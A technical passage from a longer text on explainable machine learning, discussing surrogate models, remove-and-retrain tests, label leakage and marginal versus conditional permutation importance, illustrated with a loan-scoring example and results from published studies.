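The samplers in shapr and shapiq fill each gap with values and run the original model on the completed rows. A tester can instead train a second model that accepts rows with gaps and read v(S) from its output. The meaning of this output depends on whether the second model learned from the original model's predictions or from real outcomes, and on how the tester chose the gaps.

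### Learning the model's average output

To train a surrogate model, the program repeatedly picks a past applicant, hides a random set of features and compares the surrogate's prediction g(X_S) with the original model's output f(X) for the complete row. With squared error, it minimizes

E_X E_S [(f(X) − g(X_S))²].

To find the best possible surrogate, fix a set S and the kept values x_S, and write m for E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Among applicants who share those values, a prediction g has an average squared error of

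E[(f(X) − g)² | X_S = x_S] = Var(f(X) | X_S = x_S) + (m − g)².

There is no cross term because f(X) − m averages to zero. The variance doesn't depend on g, so the error is smallest when g = m, which is the conditional value function. A well-trained surrogate therefore performs conditional removal, although nobody has modelled the distribution of the features. Covert and colleagues prove the same for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. (Absolute error would give the conditional median instead.)

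For f = x1 and a correlation of 0.9, the surrogate given only savings will have an average squared error of at least 0.19 however long it trains, because savings leave 0.19 of the variance in income unexplained.

The program runs f only on real applicants' rows, so extrapolation error in the original model hardly affects the surrogate. The lender's faulty model, which equals x1 only inside the band of plausible rows, would produce nearly the same surrogate as f = x1.

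The derivation assumes that the program chooses the gaps without looking at the row. If it hid income mainly for poor applicants, those with hidden incomes would no longer be typical of everyone with the same savings. The frequency of each set of features doesn't change the optimum, as long as every set appears sometimes, so *FW-Shapley* (2025), a method for computing Shapley values quickly, picks sets uniformly at random. Frye and colleagues instead pick them with the weights from the Shapley formula, which makes sense because a real network never reaches the optimum and has to trade errors on some sets against errors on others.

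The surrogate's input also has to distinguish a gap from a real value. Suppose a program codes low income and low savings as 1 and high ones as 0, and also writes 0 for a gap. In the first loan table, the row (0, 1) then stands for people with high income and low savings, whose prediction is 20%, and for anyone with low savings whose income is hidden, for whom the correct prediction is 38%. If all four sets of visible features are equally common, the best single prediction for this row is 36.4%, which is far too high for the first group. In the version that Olsen and Christensen describe, the input therefore includes a yes-or-no indicator for each feature. Each training row appears several times with different gaps, for example six times when there are three features.

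Frye and colleagues compared a surrogate with marginal sampling and with an autoencoder that draws replacement values. The table gives their MSEv on test data:

| Data | Marginal sampling | Autoencoder | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug consumption | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

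The first three datasets are tables. The drug data has only ten yes-or-no features, so the researchers could calculate the lowest achievable error, 0.0436. The surrogate's error was 0.0005 above this minimum, the autoencoder's was 0.0100 above it, and marginal sampling's was 0.0198 above it. The comparison favors the surrogate, which was trained to minimize the same error. The surrogate also varied less between training runs and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations for the same precision. But the tester has to train a new surrogate for each model.

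### Checking a surrogate against 4,096 models

Covert and colleagues compared a surrogate with the alternative that takes the most computation, training a separate model for every set of features. On their census data, whose 12 features give 4,096 sets, they explained a boosted-tree model's income predictions using several ways of removing features. They used the explanations from the separate models as the reference.

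The surrogate's explanations were the closest to the reference by both squared error and correlation, though marginal sampling sometimes came close. However, the surrogate's explanations were far off for more people than the other methods' were. A few such errors would barely affect a deletion score averaged over hundreds of applicants, but they could put the wrong reasons in one applicant's refusal letter. For a single letter, the lender could check the surrogate by training a separate regression for each set of columns on that applicant's deletion curve. With five columns, there are only four sets between the full set and the empty one.

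The reference is also imperfect, because the separate models were trained on people's real incomes rather than on the boosted trees' predictions. They match the original model's conditional values only if every model involved predicts the outcome as well as possible. Some of the surrogate's apparent error may therefore be a real difference between the original model's behavior and the patterns in the data.

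### Learning the outcome instead

If the surrogate's objective uses the real outcome Y instead of f(X), the model is trained to predict labels from inputs with random gaps, like the new classifier in the digit experiment. By the same derivation, its best prediction is E[Y | X_S = x_S], which doesn't involve the original model.

Retraining on labels can reverse the result of a deletion test. Suppose the lender's model is still f = x1, but repayment Y equals savings, x2, plus some noise. For the applicant at (1, 1), a model trained on labels predicts 1 from savings alone and 0.9 from income alone. With these predictions, removing income first gives an area of 0.75 and removing savings first gives 0.70. The ranking that puts savings first therefore scores better, although the lender's model never uses savings. A surrogate trained on f would give the opposite result.

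The problem disappears if the lender trains the deployed model itself on rows with random gaps. Covert and colleagues prove that at the optimum, such a model's output for an incomplete row equals the conditional average of its own outputs for complete rows. An auditor who receives a finished model can't train it this way. Ordinary loan files also complicate the method because their blanks aren't random. People might leave the savings box empty because they have none. If the same code marks both these blanks and the random gaps, the model will treat the removal of savings as evidence of low savings.

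### Remove-and-retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. (Sara Hooker, its first author, is not the Hooker of the permutation experiments.) For image classifiers it works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour.
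3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop counts in the attribution's favour.
5. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each altered dataset to average out the variation between training runs. With 18 attribution methods, five levels of removal and three image collections, that comes to 1,350 networks.

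Their case for retraining rests on an experiment with random removal. A network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly got 0.5% right after the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information evidently remained, but the original network couldn't use it. The difference between the two results doesn't measure extrapolation error alone, because a retrained network can learn to use the remaining pixels in ways the original never did.

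On the three image datasets, the basic attribution methods did no better than random rankings. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy copies of an attribution, clearly beat random rankings.

The researchers also tried ROAR on a small artificial table in which four of the 16 columns contained a signal about the label. They removed the other twelve columns first, the worst possible order in their view. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held up until they started removing the four signal columns. They took this as evidence that only ROAR had detected the bad ranking. But all 16 columns shared a strong noise term, and a least-squares model fitted to them uses the twelve other columns to subtract that noise from the four signal columns. The original model therefore did depend on the columns that the researchers called uninformative, and the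 test without retraining detected this. The retrained model could subtract the noise using the four signal columns alone.

### Two copies of the same column

If the tester removes the same columns from every row, retraining is a form of conditional removal with the outcome as its target. It therefore has the same difficulty with correlated columns, which is clearest when one column duplicates another.

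Suppose the lender's table contains annual income, monthly income and a random number. Half of the applicants have low income, and the label is whether income is low. The lender's model uses only annual income and is always right. Retrained models would have these accuracies:

| Order of removal | One column removed | Two removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| annual, monthly, random | 100% | 50% | 50% |
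| annual, random, monthly | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| random, annual, monthly | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Removing annual income alone doesn't lower accuracy, because the new model can get the same information from monthly income. The second and third orders get identical scores, although only the second correctly puts annual income first. The first order scores best because it removes both income features early, even though the lender's model never uses monthly income. If the tester had kept the original model and redrawn annual income at random, accuracy would have fallen to 50% at once.

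Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They measure accuracy at several levels of removal because a sudden drop can reveal a redundant group, although the drop can't show which member of the group the model used. For models that explicitly select features, they advise masking the ignored inputs before any retraining. In this example, the tester would remove monthly income from the start, and removing annual income would then immediately lower accuracy by 50 points. The advice works only if the tester already knows which inputs the model ignores.

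### When the gaps reveal the answer

Attributions differ from row to row, so ROAR usually removes different features from different rows. Which features are missing from a row can then carry information about its label.

In the lender's case, suppose income and savings are independent and the label is again whether income is low. An attribution ranks income first for low-income applicants and savings first for everyone else. The tester blanks the top-ranked cell in each row and retrains. Income is now blank only in the rows where it was low, so the new model is still right 100% of the time. Removing income from every row would have reduced accuracy to 50%.

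Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this leak with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Write M for the mask, meaning the pattern of gaps, x′ for the row after the tester has filled them, and Y for the label. Then

I(x′; Y) = I(x′; Y | M) + I(M; Y) − I(M; Y | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the feature values, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third subtracts the part of that information that can't be recovered from the filled row. If the tester marks gaps with a recognizable value, the whole mask can be recovered from the filled row, so the third term is 0. In the lender's example, the terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, so all of the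 measured information comes from the mask.

To measure the leak in practice, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks for small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, without any pixel values. For one attribution method, the network identified the class with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

### Making the gaps harder to recognize

Noisy linear imputation fills the gaps less conspicuously. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognize the filled pixels by their smoothness.

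The researchers ranked eight attribution methods under different versions of the test and correlated the rankings:

| Rankings compared | Average colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important removed first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important removed first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
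| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining hardly changed the rankings any more, so Rong and colleagues left it out of their test, which they call ROAD (remove and debias). Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR. Experiments on a larger collection of food photographs supported the same conclusions.

All of this evidence comes from images, where directly neighbouring pixels had a correlation of 0.89. Table columns have no such neighbours. The closest equivalent is to predict the missing column from the kept ones and add noise. If the noise has the right size, this is conditional sampling from a normal distribution. ROAD for tables would therefore depend on a good conditional sampler.

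Even correct draws wouldn't stop the leak completely. In the lender's example, replacing each blank with a random draw still leaves the retrained model 75% accurate. The tester never redraws a high income, so a low income in the altered table must belong to someone whose income really is low. Rong and colleagues also note that the mask and the filled image can't be fully independent if both depend on the class.

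### Blurred attributions score better

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised for a 2026 workshop) reports that blurring attribution maps before running the test is another way to get a good ROAR score without a good attribution. The blurring used neither the image nor the network, so it couldn't add information about how the network works. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. A second kind of smoothing improved the two scores in 74 and 76 comparisons, respectively.

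This is probably because blurring makes the removed pixels form patches. A network can reconstruct a scattered pixel from its surroundings, but not a large missing area. On photographs of birds, researchers removed half the pixels without using the model to choose them, then retrained the networks. Accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed a single random rectangle.

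The experiments cover only images, but the table with two income columns suggests that the same thing could happen with tabular data. If an attribution method gives correlated columns similar scores, ROAR removes them close together, and the retrained model's accuracy falls sooner. Conditional Shapley values tend to be similar for correlated columns, so ROAR may favour them over marginal ones regardless of which columns the model uses.

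Song and colleagues also give a two-column example that applies to tables. The columns are independent, and the label equals the first one. One model relies on the first column and another on the second. An attribution that correctly selects each model's column gets a poor score for the second model, because the label can still be read from the first column after the second is removed. An attribution that always selects the first column would score perfectly for both, although it contains no information about which model it explains.

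### Attributions that know the label

A model trained once with features removed at random can't learn to predict the label from the mask itself, because its training masks were independent of the data. This approach also needs much less compute than ROAR, since the same model can evaluate every attribution method. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that information can still leak if the attribution method has access to the true label.

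They prove it with a small example. The feature x1 is a random number between 0 and 1, x2 is always ½, and the label is 1 with probability (x1 + x2)/2. An attribution may keep only one feature. It keeps x1 when x1 supports the true label and otherwise keeps x2, which is neutral. For a row with x1 = 0.2 and a label of 1, the true label has a probability of 35% given both features but 50% given x2 alone, because hiding x1 removes the evidence against that label. Over all rows, the feature that the attribution kept therefore seems to predict the label better than both features together, with an average log-likelihood of the true label of −0.55 compared with −0.65 (higher is better).

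One of their examples is a hospital note that includes the phrase "pt denies chest pain". Given the whole note, the patient has a 55% chance of readmission. If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

Jethani and colleagues also prove that an attribution can't leak the true label on average if it depends only on the row. This includes attributions for the model's predicted class, though these can still make that class look too likely for a particular person.

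The researchers tested ten attribution methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes, restoring the most important features first. Seven of the methods, including SHAP and LIME, explain one class at a time. When given the true labels, many of these seven scored higher with some of the features than with all of them, on all three datasets. Errors in the evaluating model could have caused some of that excess. To judge how much, the researchers looked at two of their own methods, which don't use the label and so can't leak it on average. These also occasionally scored higher with some of the features than with all of them, but by less.

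The two methods, SHAP-KL and a faster version, score a set of features by how closely it reproduces all the class probabilities. Explaining the predicted class instead of the true one made the comparison with the other methods less one-sided. On the retinal photographs, the faster version averaged a log-likelihood of −1.40, while the equivalent method for single classes averaged −1.85. On the discharge notes, the single-class method did slightly better, averaging −0.627 compared with −0.634.

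None of these datasets is a table, but the proofs don't depend on the type of data. A lender can avoid this leak by explaining the predicted chance of default for every applicant, whether or not the person later defaulted. Explaining the model's loss instead would use the true label again. Covert and colleagues explained the loss in their digit experiment, so label leakage may have improved some of the insertion scores.

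## Permutation importance and its conditional versions

Like retraining, permutation importance measures a column's value over a whole dataset, but it uses the original model. Statisticians were debating marginal and conditional versions of this score years before the same debate began over Shapley values.

### Scrambling one column

Leo Breiman proposed permutation importance for random forests in 2001. The tester shuffles the income column so that each applicant gets someone else's income, runs the model again and records the added loss:

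VI_j = average L(y, f(x with column j shuffled)) − average L(y, f(x))

Here y is the true outcome and L is the loss, such as the squared error. Shuffling a column freely samples that feature from its marginal distribution. In the conditional version, each applicant gets the income of an applicant with similar values in the other columns.

A correct linear model shows how far apart the two versions can be. Suppose the outcome is y = β_1x_1 + … + β_dx_d + ε, where ε is noise that no column predicts, and the model knows the coefficients. Replacing x_j with x_j′ changes the prediction error from ε to β_j(x_j − x_j′) + ε. The noise is unrelated to both values, so the squared error rises on average by

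β_j² × E[(x_j − x_j′)²].

The average squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice its variance. With free shuffling, x_j and x_j′ are independent draws from the whole column. With conditional shuffling, they are independent draws from the values found among applicants who share the other columns. The importances are therefore

2β_j² Var(x_j)  and  2β_j² E[Var(x_j | the other features)].

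In the example of the lender's model f = x1, income and savings have unit variance and a correlation of 0.9, so savings leave 0.19 of the variance in income unexplained. Income therefore scores 2 with free shuffling and 0.38 with conditional shuffling. The model is right on every possible row, so none of this difference comes from extrapolation error.

*Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (Khan, Saarela and Kustra, 2025) gives the marginal importance formula for additive models in general. If a feature enters the true function only through its own term f_j(x_j), its marginal importance is 2Var[f_j(x_j)], however strongly it is correlated with the other features.

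Savings score 0 under both versions, because the model doesn't use them and the tester changes only one column at a time.

### What each version tests

Free shuffling makes a column independent of both the outcome and the other columns. The matching null hypothesis is that x_j is independent of the outcome and the other features together, so a feature can violate it just by being correlated with another feature. Conditional shuffling preserves the column's dependence on the other columns and removes only its remaining dependence on the outcome. Its null hypothesis is that x_j is independent of the outcome given the other features, meaning that it adds no information about the outcome beyond what they provide.

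To see how free shuffling can mislead as a test of relevance, suppose repayment equals income plus noise, so savings add nothing once income is known. The lender might have any of three models:

| Model | Income, free | Savings, free | Income, conditional | Savings, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| f = (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0 |
| f = x1 inside the band, the average of the two outside it | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0 |

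The second model splits its weight between the columns, as many fitted models do when two columns are nearly interchangeable. Its score of 0.45 for savings correctly reflects how much the model depends on savings, but is not evidence that savings help to predict repayment. The third model is the faulty one from earlier, which makes errors only on implausible rows, and its score of 0.41 comes entirely from extrapolation error. Conditional shuffling gives savings a score of 0 in every case, because the replacement savings have the same relation to income and repayment as the real ones.

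*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) found two reasons why random forests give correlated columns high importance scores. Trees prefer these columns when choosing splits, and shuffling each column without regard to the others then gives them a further advantage. A later letter, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* (2014), calls these high scores "not outright wrong", since there is more than one concept of importance, but warns that they may surprise people used to regression coefficients.

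Extrapolation error can also lower a score, as it does for income in the third row. Khan and colleagues found errors in both directions with XGBoost, a program for boosted trees. They simulated an outcome from more than 50 columns, two of which had a true marginal importance of 8. When those two had a correlation of 0.9, XGBoost overstated the importance of one of them at training sizes from 2,000 to 25,000 rows and reached the right value only at 50,000. When five more columns almost determined the second of the two, XGBoost understated its importance at every size. An analyst therefore can't correct for correlation just by lowering the scores of correlated columns.

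### Leaving the column out

To compute leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance, the analyst deletes one column, trains a new model on the rest and records the rise in loss. This method needs no replacement values. It is a form of remove-and-retrain that deletes the same column from every row.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) proves that LOCO equals half the conditional permutation importance if the loss is squared error and every model is the best possible one. Without income, the lender's best prediction is 0.9 times savings, and the squared error rises by 0.19, half the conditional permutation importance of 0.38. LOCO is smaller because it compares the real income with its conditional average, while conditional permutation compares it with a random draw from its conditional distribution, which varies as much as the real value does.

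The equality does not hold for imperfect models. The model f = (x1 + x2)/2 gives income only half its proper weight, so half the conditional importance of income is 0.095 instead of 0.19. Deleting income and retraining raises the squared error above the noise from 0.05 to 0.19, an increase of 0.14. LOCO therefore measures how much a column helps the analyst's modelling procedure, whereas conditional permutation measures how much it helps one fitted model.

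With squared error, both tests also have a slightly weaker null hypothesis than full conditional independence. Du and colleagues show that a feature scores zero whenever it doesn't change the *average* outcome given the other features, so both tests would miss a column that predicted only how widely repayments vary.

Both scores are zero for duplicated columns, such as annual and monthly income in the earlier example, so someone who deleted every column with a zero score would lose income entirely. Du and colleagues instead describe shared information by transforming the columns into independent ones, scoring those, and mapping the scores back to the original columns. Each income column then gets full credit for the signal the two share. Du and colleagues warn against using these scores to choose a minimal set of columns, for which LOCO and conditional permutation are better suited.

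### Four ways to shuffle conditionally

**Shuffling within groups.** The simplest method sorts applicants into groups by their other columns and shuffles only within each group. The width of the groups matters. For the model f = (x1 + x2)/2, shuffling each column within equal-sized groups of the other gives these importances on a very large dataset:

| Number of groups | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
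| 1 (free shuffling) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| exact conditional shuffling | 0.19 | 0 |

Even with ten groups, savings keep a small positive score, which would be significant in a test on enough rows. Strobl and colleagues form the groups separately for each tree in the forest, using the points where the tree already splits on the correlated columns. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, later made a threshold in the procedure adjustable, so that users can move the score towards the marginal or the conditional version. When many columns are correlated with the one under test, the groups have to be wide to contain enough rows, which makes the method more like free shuffling.

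**Shuffling residuals.** Borgonovo and colleagues convert every column to normal scores, predict each applicant's income score from the other columns, and shuffle only the prediction errors. An applicant with a savings score of 1 has a predicted income score of 0.9. If that applicant receives another person's error of −0.3, the new score is 0.6, which corresponds to the income at the 73rd percentile. As with the copula sampler, the replacements stay within the column's observed range, and they have the right distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the data. Shuffling errors without converting to normal scores produced some values outside the range.

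Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015 to select features while limiting false discoveries. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a column, made without using the outcome. Swapping any set of columns with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns and knockoffs unchanged. Watson and Wright's conditional predictive impact (2021) replaces a column with its knockoff and tests whether the loss rises.

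The swapping condition is stricter than the requirement on a single conditional draw, but it still lets a knockoff depend on the value it replaces. For f = x1 at a correlation of 0.9, a knockoff sampler that treats both columns alike can give income any importance from 0, if the knockoff is an exact copy, to 0.40. A fresh conditional draw always gives 0.38. Knockoff scores therefore depend on the choice of sampler, and an important feature is hard to detect when its knockoff is close to the original.

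cARFi, the test by Blesch and colleagues, draws replacements from an adversarial random forest, the generator described earlier. The analyst fits the generator on the training features without the outcome, draws several replacements for each test row, and averages the increase in loss over the draws. A one-sided t-test then checks whether the average over all rows is above zero. Unlike a knockoff sampler, the generator can condition on a new set of columns without being refitted.

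### Error rates and power

Blesch and colleagues tested cARFi on 10,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 rows and ten normally distributed columns. Neighbouring columns had a correlation of 0.5, and the columns' coefficients ranged from 0 to 0.9. With a minimum leaf size of 20, the test kept false findings at 5%. Its power, the share of datasets in which it detected a real effect, rose with the coefficient and reached 100% for neural networks, support vector machines and random forests. Power also reached 100% for linear models on linear data, but the linear model missed effects when the relationship was nonlinear, because a test based on a model's loss can't detect information the model doesn't use.

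A second simulation used two normally distributed columns and two categorical columns with ten levels each. Only one column of each type added information beyond the other columns. cARFi performed about as well as sequential knockoffs, which suit mixed data, and mostly controlled false findings. Simple Gaussian knockoffs, applied to categories coded as zeros and ones, detected the useful categorical column only in very large samples. For both cARFi and knockoffs, averaging over 20 replacements per row improved power and made the error rate more stable, especially in small samples. With 20 replacements, cARFi was also much faster than knockoffs.

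These error rates depend on the quality of the draws. The t-test assumes that the generator's conditional distribution is correct and does not account for the uncertainty in estimating it, so strong dependence between the columns could produce more false findings than the nominal 5%.

When Blesch and colleagues conditioned on all the other columns in records of hourly bike rentals, the importance of hour, temperature and humidity fell considerably. The importance of the workday column barely changed, which makes sense because whether a day is a working day can't be predicted from the weather or season. Conditioning on season alone removed most of temperature's importance. An analyst can test a few conditioning sets like this to find which column makes another redundant, which a single conditional score can't show.

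### Whether conditional scores are too low

Hooker and Mentch advised analysts in 2019 to stop shuffling columns freely. Borgonovo and colleagues argued the same in 2026, and their clearest example is a regression on Boston house prices. When they shuffled the column for large-lot zoning freely, its importance was about 220. House values in the data have a variance of 84, so the regression did far worse with the shuffled column than if it had predicted the average value for every house. The importance fell to 0.72 when they shuffled residuals instead, and to 54 when they used knockoffs.

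In a correct linear model, marginal importance exceeds conditional importance by a factor of 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the column's variance that the other columns explain. A drop from 220 to 0.72 would require an R² of 0.997, which is hard to believe, so most of the drop must be extrapolation error. The neural network's result is less clear. Under free shuffling, its score for the highway-access column was about four times its conditional score. Borgonovo and colleagues call this inflation, but an R² of 0.75 would produce the same factor in a perfect model. Free shuffling had little effect on the random forest's scores.

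Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, agree that free shuffling is unreliable for correlated columns but consider the conditional scores just as bad. Suppose the lender's model computes income + savings + 0.5 × missed payments, where missed payments are independent of the other two columns. All three columns have unit variance, and income and savings have a correlation of 0.9. The conditional importances are 0.38 for income, 0.38 for savings and 0.5 for missed payments, so missed payments rank first even though their coefficient is half as large. Zhu and Apley also point out that a correlation in the training data may not last. If someone later changes income and savings independently, both will affect the predictions as strongly as their coefficients imply.

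*The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010) found a similar pattern in an earlier simulation of random forests. When trees could choose among several columns at each split, conditional scores favoured strong predictors that were uncorrelated with the rest, and marginal scores favoured the correlated ones. Neither set of scores matched the formula that generated the data, and the conditional scores also varied a lot.

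Whether 0.38 is too low depends on how the analyst will use it. A lender deciding whether to keep paying for income data needs to know how much income adds to the prediction when savings are already known, and 0.38 is the right basis for that decision. If the lender wants to know how strongly the model responds to income, the coefficient measures that, and the conditional score obscures it.

### Adding up small changes

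Zhu and Apley's alternative answers the second question while mostly avoiding implausible rows. It builds on accumulated local effects, or ALE, which they introduced for plotting the effect of a feature:

1. Divide the range of income into intervals with equal numbers of applicants.
2. For each applicant in an interval, run the model with income at the upper end and at the lower end, keep the other columns unchanged, and subtract.
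3. Average these differences within each interval, and add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest.

The result is a curve of the model's response to income, and the curve's variance over the applicants is income's importance score. For f = x1, the curve is a straight line with a slope of 1, so income scores 1 and savings score 0 at any correlation. These scores are half those from free shuffling, but no applicant's income moves further than the width of an interval. The outermost intervals can still be wide, so a few rows may be implausible.

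Averaging within intervals can cancel interactions. If income raises the prediction for half the applicants and lowers it for the rest, the curve may be flat. Zhu and Apley therefore propose a version that links similar applicants in neighbouring intervals into paths, adds up the differences along each path and measures the variance over all the paths.

Zhu and Apley tested the ALE scores on neural networks trained on 200 rows, with two columns that had a correlation of about 0.97 and nearly equal true importance. Averaged over 100 training runs, free shuffling, marginal Shapley values and the ALE scores all came close to the right values. But relative to their averages, the first two varied two to four times as much as the ALE scores, and in many runs they made one column look much more important than the other. This agrees with the earlier finding that networks extrapolate differently from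 one training run to the next. Zhu and Apley left conditional scores out of the simulations because they consider them unsuitable, so the experiments don't compare conditional scores with ALE scores.

Borgonovo and colleagues had less success with two ALE-based scores of their own. In their simulation, one score gave the two correlated columns the same importance as independent columns with equal coefficients. Zhu and Apley would want this result, but it differs from the conditional value that Borgonovo and colleagues treat as the truth. The other score produced a poor ranking. It squares the difference within each interval instead of adding up the differences first, so its value shrinks as the intervals get narrower.

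### Detecting extrapolation in a random forest

An analyst with a random forest might first check whether free shuffling causes much extrapolation, using the test proposed in *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025). Before training, the analyst adds a column of random numbers independent of everything else. After shuffling a column, the program finds the leaf each altered row lands in for every tree and measures the average distance from the row to the training rows in that leaf. If shuffling income produces larger distances than shuffling the random column, the forest is relying on training rows that don't resemble the altered ones. A permutation test gives a p-value for the difference.

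In a simulation with two correlated columns and six independent ones, the p-values for the correlated pair were at most about 0.0002, while the median p-values for the independent columns were well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between two columns that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are uncorrelated even though they determine each other almost completely. At a correlation of 0.25 the results were ambiguous, with the middle half of the p-values running from about 0.33 to 0.73.

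A low p-value doesn't show that the forest's outputs are wrong, or by how much. Foote and Krizanc judge the size of the distortion by comparing marginal with conditional importance, but the two can differ even without distortion because they measure different things. In one of their simulations, eight columns contribute equally to the outcome, and six of them form two groups of three with correlations of 0.75 within each group. If the columns have unit variance, a perfect model has a marginal importance of 2 for every column and a conditional importance of 0.71 for those six. The test would be more informative alongside a model with a known formula.

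TRIP works only for tree-based models, and the distances become meaningless in wide tables. With 50 to 150 rows and up to 250 columns, the p-values of dependent columns rose until the test no longer detected those columns. Foote and Krizanc suggest combining columns into a few groups and running the test on the groups.

### Confidence intervals for conditional Shapley importance

Conditional permutation tests always keep every other column. Gnasso instead provides confidence intervals for a score that covers all subsets. It measures how well the features in S predict the model's own output,

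V(S) = −E[(f(X) − v(S))²],

where v(S) is the conditional value function, and then applies the Shapley formula to V. The scores add up to the variance of the model's output. For f = x1 and a correlation of 0.9, income gets 0.595 and savings get 0.405.

To compute an interval, the program fits the conditional sampler on part of the data and calculates each remaining row's contribution to the score. It repeats this until it has covered every row, then builds the interval from the average contribution and its standard error. With five independent columns and 500 rows, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. The test flagged a column with no effect in 5% of runs and one with a coefficient of 0.25 in 99%. The intervals are too narrow for strongly correlated columns, as described earlier, so the error rates are least reliable for those columns, where the choice between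 marginal and conditional sampling matters most.

A significant result from the conditional Shapley test also means something different from a significant conditional permutation score. In one simulation, the model was f = 2·x1 + x3, and x2 had a correlation of 0.8 with x1. Although the model doesn't use x2, its conditional Shapley importance is 1.28, and the test detected it in all 60 runs. The marginal version of the test flagged x2 in 5% of runs, and the conditional permutation importance of x2 is exactly 0. Given enough data, the conditional Shapley test will find a column significant unless it adds nothing to *any* subset of the others, including the empty one, so almost any column correlated with a used one will be significant. On records of concrete strength and of Californian house prices, all eight columns in each table were significant after correction for multiple tests, so these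 results don't show which columns the model could do without.
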